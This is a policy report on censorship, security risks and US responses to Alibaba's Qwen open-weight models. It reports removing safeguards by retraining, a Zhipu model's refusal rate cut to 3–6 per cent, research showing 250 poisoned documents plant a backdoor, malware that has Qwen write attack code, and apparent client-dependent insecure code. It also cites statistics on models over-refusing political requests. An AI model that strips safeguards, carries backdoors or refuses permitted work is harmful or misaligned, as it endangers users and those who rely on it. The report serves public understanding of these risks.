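Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse and also run a filter, a separate program that checks each question and answer. The filter stays on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals. Those refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, and anyone who can train the model further can change them. People without that skill can download a version that someone else has altered.

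This is true of every open-weight model, American or Chinese. A refusal test therefore measures how the model responds to ordinary users, but not what a determined user can get from it. The model's abilities matter more for determined users, so the lack of capability tests for Qwen3 is a more serious gap than the lack of refusal tests.

### What the Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) explain in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that a February 2024 standard turned these principles into tests. Alibaba was among the 35 institutions that drafted the standard.

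| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions a model must refuse concern socialist core values and discrimination. But a model that refused every political question would fail the third test, so developers have a reason to train models to give approved answers on some subjects instead of refusing. The standard also requires developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and bars them from using material that China blocks, including Wikipedia.

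In August 2024 a government standards institute and Fudan University released 2,100 practice questions. One asks how a writer could depict the Communist Party's failures without criticising its leaders directly. None of the questions mentions Xi Jinping or the Tiananmen Square massacre by name, so developers must be getting their rules on those subjects elsewhere.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, not to weights downloaded abroad. But Alibaba also offers Qwen in China, and it probably had little reason to train a separate version for foreign users.

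### Refusals, slanted answers and filters

A model can censor by refusing a question or by giving a one-sided answer. A hosted service can also use a filter to block the question or delete the answer. When Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates, the chatbot produced several names, but the whole text vanished once it began to write "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name. Slides by the Censored Planet Lab, which studies internet censorship, show the messages that Chinese AI services send when they block a question. Some are software error codes, which come from the service, not the model.

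The most direct evidence on Qwen3 comes from SpeechMap, a public research project that tested it in May 2025, within weeks of its release. The anoni.net community summarises the results in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). The open-weight models broadly censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese, but also in English and, less consistently, in Finnish. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max returned many API errors, which SpeechMap took as a sign of an additional filter. People who run Qwen3 on their own computers avoid any such filter, but not the censorship trained into the weights.

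For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, RSF put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the chatbots of DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba. DeepSeek's chatbot refused most often, while Alibaba's gave longer answers, some of them false. It called reports of "concentration camps" for Uyghurs "baseless speculation" and described the camps as vocational training centres. Such slanted answers can mislead users more than refusals because they give no sign that anything is missing. RSF tested the hosted chatbots, so its results do not separate the effects of the model's training from those of the service's filters.

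### How much censorship survives retraining

Ito and Takaguchi tested whether censorship carries over into models that Japanese companies build on Qwen. They put 300 questions from the practice set, in Chinese, to each of 25 models. A program searched the 7,500 answers for phrases that signal refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or hedging, such as "As an AI language model". The Qwen average below is calculated from their scores for individual models.

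| Group | Models | Refused or hedged | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0 to 67.0% |
| Qwen models only | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7 to 67.0% |
| Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0 to 35.7% |
| Western models (all Llama) | 4 | 5.8% | 0 to 21.3% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages for the derivatives and the Western models. Two derivatives never refused or hedged, a third did so in 11 per cent of its answers and the fourth in 35.7 per cent. Nearly all the Western refusals came from one model, Llama 2 13B. Not every refusal is political censorship, because some of the questions ask for help spreading false information, which a Western developer might also train a model to refuse.

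A search for set refusal phrases also misses slanted answers. One derivative's answer to a question about Uyghur independence called the movement "illegal, violent and destructive" but contained no refusal phrase. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and found that the two derivatives with no refusals had lost much of the political slant.

Four derivatives are too few to estimate how often retrained models keep the censorship, and all four were based on versions of Qwen older than Qwen3. But the study shows that retraining abroad can leave the censorship largely in place or remove most of it. All four models were further trained on Japanese text, so that training alone cannot explain the difference.

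### Whether the language of the question matters

The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, found signs that English speakers may get more slanted answers. It asked Qwen3-Omni, a September 2025 model that accepts speech, whether negative foreign opinion of China is a national security risk. In Chinese and Danish, the model answered in detail and described how the state tries to manage public opinion. In English, it avoided the question and repeated official positions. Its researcher Alex Colville suggested that Chinese regulators see English speakers as a priority audience.

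These findings rest on only one question asked three times in each language, and Colville called them preliminary. Other tests had mixed results. SpeechMap found Qwen3's censorship strongest in Chinese, while RSF found almost no difference between Chinese, English, French and Japanese. CAISI measured the share of the Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with, which for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These tests covered different models and measured different things, so together they support only the conclusion that asking in English does not reliably avoid the censorship.

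In a later test, the China Media Project asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The model listed only achievements, although Pew Research Center polls show broadly negative views of China. When the researchers got it to write out the guidelines behind its answer, it wrote that it should stay positive about China but neutral about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. This list is not a reliable record of how Alibaba trained the model, especially since the researchers' prompt implied that guidelines existed, but the contrast between countries is better evidence. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) cited the test as a sign that Chinese models now promote Beijing's views as well as refusing questions.

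### Tests of later Qwen models

In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

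A few days later, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported new research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS described Qwen as a single model, but the tests above show that Qwen models censor to different degrees.

The anoni.net community's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* also covers two tests from October 2026. Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B, and another language model judged 98 of the answers censored. After Interpretic altered the weights, the number fell to four. People can therefore alter open weights to remove political censorship as well as safeguards. But Interpretic warned that an uncensored answer is not necessarily correct.

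In the other test, the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the client named in the instructions. Known attacks worked on 70 per cent of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo could not tell whether anyone had intended this. It tested one model on one task, which it had picked from eleven because it showed the clearest gap. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen, so they have an interest in finding faults in the original. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English version of the article, reports no independent replication of either result and no response from the Qwen team.

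Interpretic took its questions from a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, which compared Chinese models with models from other countries. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. If the censorship came only from Chinese-language training text, asking in English should have removed most of it. This suggests that developers' deliberate choices also play a part.

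### Chinese state media in American models

Beijing's influence also extends to American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent.

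To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons with the original. The researchers could not repeat this experiment on closed models, so they asked those models the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus.

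Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, found a related problem when it asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. On average they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group.

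Neither study shows that Beijing set out to influence these American models. The models could have picked up the slant from ordinary web text, whereas Alibaba has to meet a content standard that it helped to draft. But the Nature results make American models a poor neutral baseline for tests in Chinese. If their Chinese answers lean towards Beijing, comparing Qwen with them will understate Qwen's slant.

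## The US national-security arguments

American politicians began arguing about Chinese AI models in January 2025 and focused mostly on DeepSeek for the first four months. Alibaba released QwQ-32B and Qwen3 in that period but drew little notice in Washington. By late 2026, two House committees had investigated an American company's use of Qwen, and the Pentagon had put Alibaba on a blacklist.

### The debate from January to May 2025

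On 29 January, the day Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI to China, and joint research and investment. Hawley presented it as a response to DeepSeek, but its text covered every Chinese developer. Downloading QwQ-32B could have counted as an import, and a wilful violation would have carried up to 20 years in prison.

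The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, published two weeks earlier, dealt only with exports and did not limit what Americans could download from China. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The department exempted open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

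In March, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It called DeepSeek state-controlled, compared it to the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. OpenAI wanted the United States and its close allies to ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. That wording could have covered Qwen, though OpenAI's argument was about DeepSeek. OpenAI sells closed models that compete with both. On 16 April, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which was also about DeepSeek, chiefly its handling of user data, censorship and suspected copying of American models.

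Alibaba itself became a target of US criticism in May. The New York Times reported that White House and congressional officials had questioned Apple about the terms of its plan to use Alibaba's AI on iPhones sold in China. They feared that the deal would help Alibaba improve its models and spread censored chatbots. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, described Alibaba as a prime example of Chinese companies working with the country's military. The dispute was about Apple helping a Chinese company inside China, and had little to do with the safety of Americans who used Qwen.

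### The House investigation of Airbnb

Airbnb prompted that second question. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) traces the inquiry to October 2025, when Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. On 29 April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee, opened a joint investigation. They also questioned Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and later the delivery company DoorDash.

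In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee listed three dangers: censorship, weak safeguards, and the exposure of data sent through an API. The test results they cited were for DeepSeek's models, but the chairmen applied them to Qwen, arguing that it must obey the same Chinese content rules and so has "identical structural vulnerabilities". That conclusion does not follow, because the rules require political censorship but do not determine how readily a model will write malware or how secure its code is.

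Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls each day. Airbnb had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

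### Whether user data reaches China

Anyone who uses Qwen Chat or Alibaba's API sends text to Alibaba, sometimes in large amounts. Fedasiuk (2026) notes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 can carry up to 100,000 words, including background documents and earlier conversation. A startup that builds a coding assistant on such an API sends the provider pieces of its own code with every request.

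This is a sound argument against using Alibaba's hosted services for sensitive work. It applied to every user of Qwen2.5-Max, which Alibaba offered only as a hosted service. But it does not apply to weights running on American servers, because weights alone cannot open a network connection. According to Prokerala, the two committees accepted that hosting in the United States makes customers' data much less likely to end up in China.

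A company still faces some risk if it lets a model send messages or run programs, because a model with a hidden flaw could pass data to an outsider. How likely this is depends on the model's weights.

### Whether the weights hide harmful behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and a British government institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it, so the model can pass every standard test.

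The backdoor in that experiment only made the model write gibberish. The experiment is also relevant to American models, since anyone can put 250 documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. Chinese models raise the further concern that the developer itself might be the attacker. Alibaba controls the whole training process and does not publish its data, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it planted a backdoor.

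No public evidence shows that Alibaba has planted a backdoor in Qwen, but tests are so bad at finding backdoors that this is only weak reassurance. Hirundo's finding of weaker code for an American defence contractor is suggestive but rests on one task. Fedasiuk also mentions 352,000 suspicious files that the company Protect AI found on Hugging Face. That count covers models from all uploaders and is not evidence against Alibaba in particular.

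Airbnb cannot remove the risk of a backdoor by choosing where it runs the model. Customising the model might erase a backdoor or leave it in place, just as retraining in Japan had mixed effects on Qwen's censorship. The potential harm depends on the model's task. A backdoor could distort summaries of support calls, or give an attacker access to the company's systems if the model writes software. Airbnb does have one advantage over customers of a hosted model, because its copy stays the same until Airbnb replaces it, so it uses the same version it tested.

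### Whether free models help attackers

Criminals and hostile governments can download Qwen as easily as companies such as Airbnb can. Fedasiuk reports that Google has identified malware that prompts Qwen models to write code during an attack. One such program, which Google linked to Russian state hackers, accessed a Qwen model through Hugging Face.

The most serious evidence concerns other developers' models from 2026. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote in the foreword to their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, that the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks on its own. They added that an attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean financial institutions. Researchers cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and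 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

These are reasons to worry about any capable open-weight model, since an American one with the same abilities would help attackers just as much. The argument is also a poor reason to stop American companies from using Qwen, because Airbnb's use of it for customer service doesn't affect what a hacker can do with a separate copy. The danger was probably small for QwQ-32B and Qwen3, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, though nobody published the tests that would settle the question.

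### Whether cheap models create dependence

The chairmen mainly argue by analogy with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying their equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the original.

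The analogy holds well for tracing but less well for cost, because replacing a model requires no physical work on mobile-phone towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost at once. Airbnb said that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with Chesky's remark a year earlier, unless Airbnb had cut its use of Qwen in the meantime or the remark was imprecise.

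In one respect, open weights protect a company from its supplier. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen or raise its price, while American developers of closed models can do both, and the US government can force them to switch a model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers in June 2026 after an order from the Commerce Department.

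Airbnb does depend on Alibaba for future releases. A company that has built its tools, tests and staff expertise around Qwen will want newer versions, and Alibaba has since closed its flagship model and put conditions on another large one. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that dependence varies with how much else comes from the same supplier, such as cloud services and hardware. A government that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud is therefore much more exposed than Airbnb.

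The chairmen also worry about American developers, who struggle to match free models. This concern is partly about competition, and it becomes a security argument only if American companies stop making open-weight models, leaving developers with no domestic substitute.

### What Chinese law can compel

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". Alibaba could hardly refuse, because it is a Chinese company with most of its business in China. This argument applies to Chinese developers in particular, though American law can also force companies to hand over data.

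The law makes some of the other risks more serious but adds little where they are absent. Beijing could use it to obtain text that customers send to Alibaba's servers or to order changes to a model before its release, but not to access a copy already running in an American data centre. Alibaba does not hold Airbnb's customer records from these systems, so it has none to hand over. The legal risk returns whenever Airbnb installs a new version of Qwen, since Alibaba could have altered that version under orders. The state could make such demands under the law, but the law is not evidence that it has done so.

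### Accusations of copying and military use

American officials also object to how Chinese companies build their models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing from American AI companies on an "industrial scale" through distillation. On 8 September, in an advisory described by Bot Mutiny, three US security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of using this method, probably with their government's knowledge. The FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the government could impose sanctions for such theft.

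Published accounts of these accusations do not mention QwQ-32B or Qwen3. Alibaba says it distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger Qwen3 models. Even if the accusations are true of later models, they are a reason to punish Alibaba or to guard American models better, and they do not make Airbnb's copy more dangerous. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts to guard its models and said its measures had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent.

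The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. But any army can download open-weight models, including American models, and the Chinese army would still have the Chinese models if every American company stopped using them.

### The case against a ban

Fedasiuk regards the risks as serious but opposes a ban because he thinks the government could not enforce it. Copies of Qwen and DeepSeek are hosted on dozens of sites, and a ban broad enough to be effective would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no link to Chinese intelligence. Khawam similarly argues that export controls work only if officials apply them before a developer publishes the weights. Zhipu, for example, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to a company, but people still download its models.

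A ban could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive ideas as well as express them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code. This protection extends less clearly to weights, which nobody can read as text. Supporters of a ban can cite the Supreme Court's decision of January 2025 upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the Court relied on the data TikTok collected from its American users. Running Alibaba's weights on an American server sends the company no data, so the government would need another justification.

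Researchers would lose a great deal from a ban on Chinese models. The s1 experiment, the open-model tests of emergent misalignment and the work on random rewards all used Qwen weights. Researchers looking for backdoors and censorship in Chinese models also need the weights, so a ban without an exemption for them would make these hidden risks harder to study. Hawley's bill would also have stopped Americans from working with Chinese researchers.

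### Narrower remedies

Congress has mostly turned to limiting what the government buys. Such limits are easier to justify than a ban, because a government may choose its own suppliers and its systems hold sensitive data. The joint report's recommendations would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies would first have to find the models they already use. AsiaOne reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

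Derivative models make such limits hard to write. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 that names Alibaba and covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one, including by distillation. The two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers would probably be covered, even though their weights came from Meta. An agency would often have to trust the seller's account of how a model was made.

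Labelling would help with this. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. The Trump administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A label that disclosed only the use of a Chinese model would not distinguish Thomson Reuters, which runs a "substantially retrained" version of Qwen on its own infrastructure, from a company that sends customer data to an API in China. Fedasiuk's proposal is better on this point because he would have companies disclose where they process and store data. He concedes that labels will catch "the negligent, not the indifferent".

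Testing would supply the evidence that the debate lacks. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It calls for more testing combined with direct action against Chinese developers. Fedasiuk would require models on American cloud services to meet a minimum score on tests of their safeguards. That might have hindered the malware that accessed Qwen through Hugging Face, but a determined attacker can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Such tests would also miss a well-hidden backdoor. They are most useful for measuring dangerous abilities and finding ordinary security flaws.

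Better American open-weight models would do the most to reduce dependence. The committees found that the top American one ranked tenth on the list they consulted, behind six Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen want the government to give American developers access to federal computing resources and buy their products. Companies are already trying to close the gap. In October 2026, the startup Reflection AI released Beam, an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Airbnb could switch to such a model and keep control of its servers. Attackers could also download it, so better American models would not address misuse.

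### The position in late 2026

As of October 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. In November officials were still discussing the disclosure plan, partly because it would avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. The joint report came out on 20 November, hours after President Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

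| Measure | Status | What it means for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba added in June 2026 | Limits Pentagon contracts, with wider purchasing limits from 2027 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposed | Would bar the Defense Department from using Alibaba's models and their derivatives |
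| Public disclosure rule | Under discussion in November 2026 | Would make companies reveal their use of Chinese models |

The Pentagon listing is the only one of these measures in force. It does not stop Airbnb or anyone else from downloading Qwen. Alibaba sued in June, and told Global Times that it is not a military company and that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious" (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). In October, a federal judge sided with Alibaba on a narrower point, ruling that the government cannot deny companies Pentagon contracts merely because they work with firms that lobby for Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

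That ruling left Alibaba on the list. On 27 November, McCarthy (2026) wrote in *Alibaba's U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect* that courts were highly unlikely to overturn the listing. This may be too confident. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had just removed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec under a court order, because it had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the fund's stake in the company. Judges will evidently correct such a factual error, but Alibaba would have to show one in its own case.

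Beijing may restrict these models before Washington does. The chairmen cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. A clampdown would stop new releases without affecting existing copies, so Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it has but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.
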